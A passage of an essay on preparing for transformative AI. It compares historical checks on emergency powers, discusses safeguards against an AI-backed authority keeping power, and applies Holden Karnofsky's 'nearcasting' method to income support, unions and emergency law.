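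Both countries had set a time limit. In Britain, people whom Churchill didn't control could enforce it. Labour could leave the coalition, Parliament voted every year on whether to postpone the election again, and the army would obey whoever won. Churchill could also lose office and later regain it, as he did in 1951. Hitler spent his first months removing the people who might have objected when the four years were up. He never meant to give power back, and no clause in the act could have forced him to.

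An interim authority with AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would have less reason to fear disobedience than Churchill did. A country could reduce this danger by letting a separate body, such as a court, switch those systems off, or by making emergency powers lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them. In the United States, by contrast, a president can renew a national emergency every year without asking Congress, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it over a veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

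### Assuming that it happens soon

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means working out what people should do if the key events in AI happen soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky worried that the same action could help under one theory of AI and do harm under another. For example, a careful company that races ahead might keep a reckless one from winning, or it might make everybody less careful. He thought such questions were too hard to answer for an unspecified future decade.

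His main example is an imaginary company called Magma. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, using a known training method. It also has between six months and two years to make the AI safe. Magma's managers can't say that society will adapt, because they have to decide which tests to run and when to stop.

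Karnofsky used the method mainly for questions about AI safety, but it also works for economic and political decisions. Suppose a company tells the White House in January 2027 that its AI will be able to do nearly all office work within a year. Officials who wanted to support incomes could start from the pandemic payments of 2020, which began to reach bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed. But that law excluded adults whose parents claimed them as dependants, including many students. A payment with the same rule in 2027 would miss some of the young people who seem to be having the most trouble finding work.

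Unions negotiating contracts that year could ask for shares while employers still needed their members. The president would have to decide whether to slow the company down before he knew what its rivals or China would do. His lawyers could offer him emergency powers that he could renew himself, and Congress would have a few months to change that.

Nearcasting becomes less useful the longer AGI takes to arrive. If it comes in 2040, the tax agency, the unions and relations with China may all have changed, and a plan written for 2027 could be badly out of date. Some of the preparations would be worth making anyway. For example, paying adult dependants and letting Congress decide whether an emergency continues would also help in the next pandemic.
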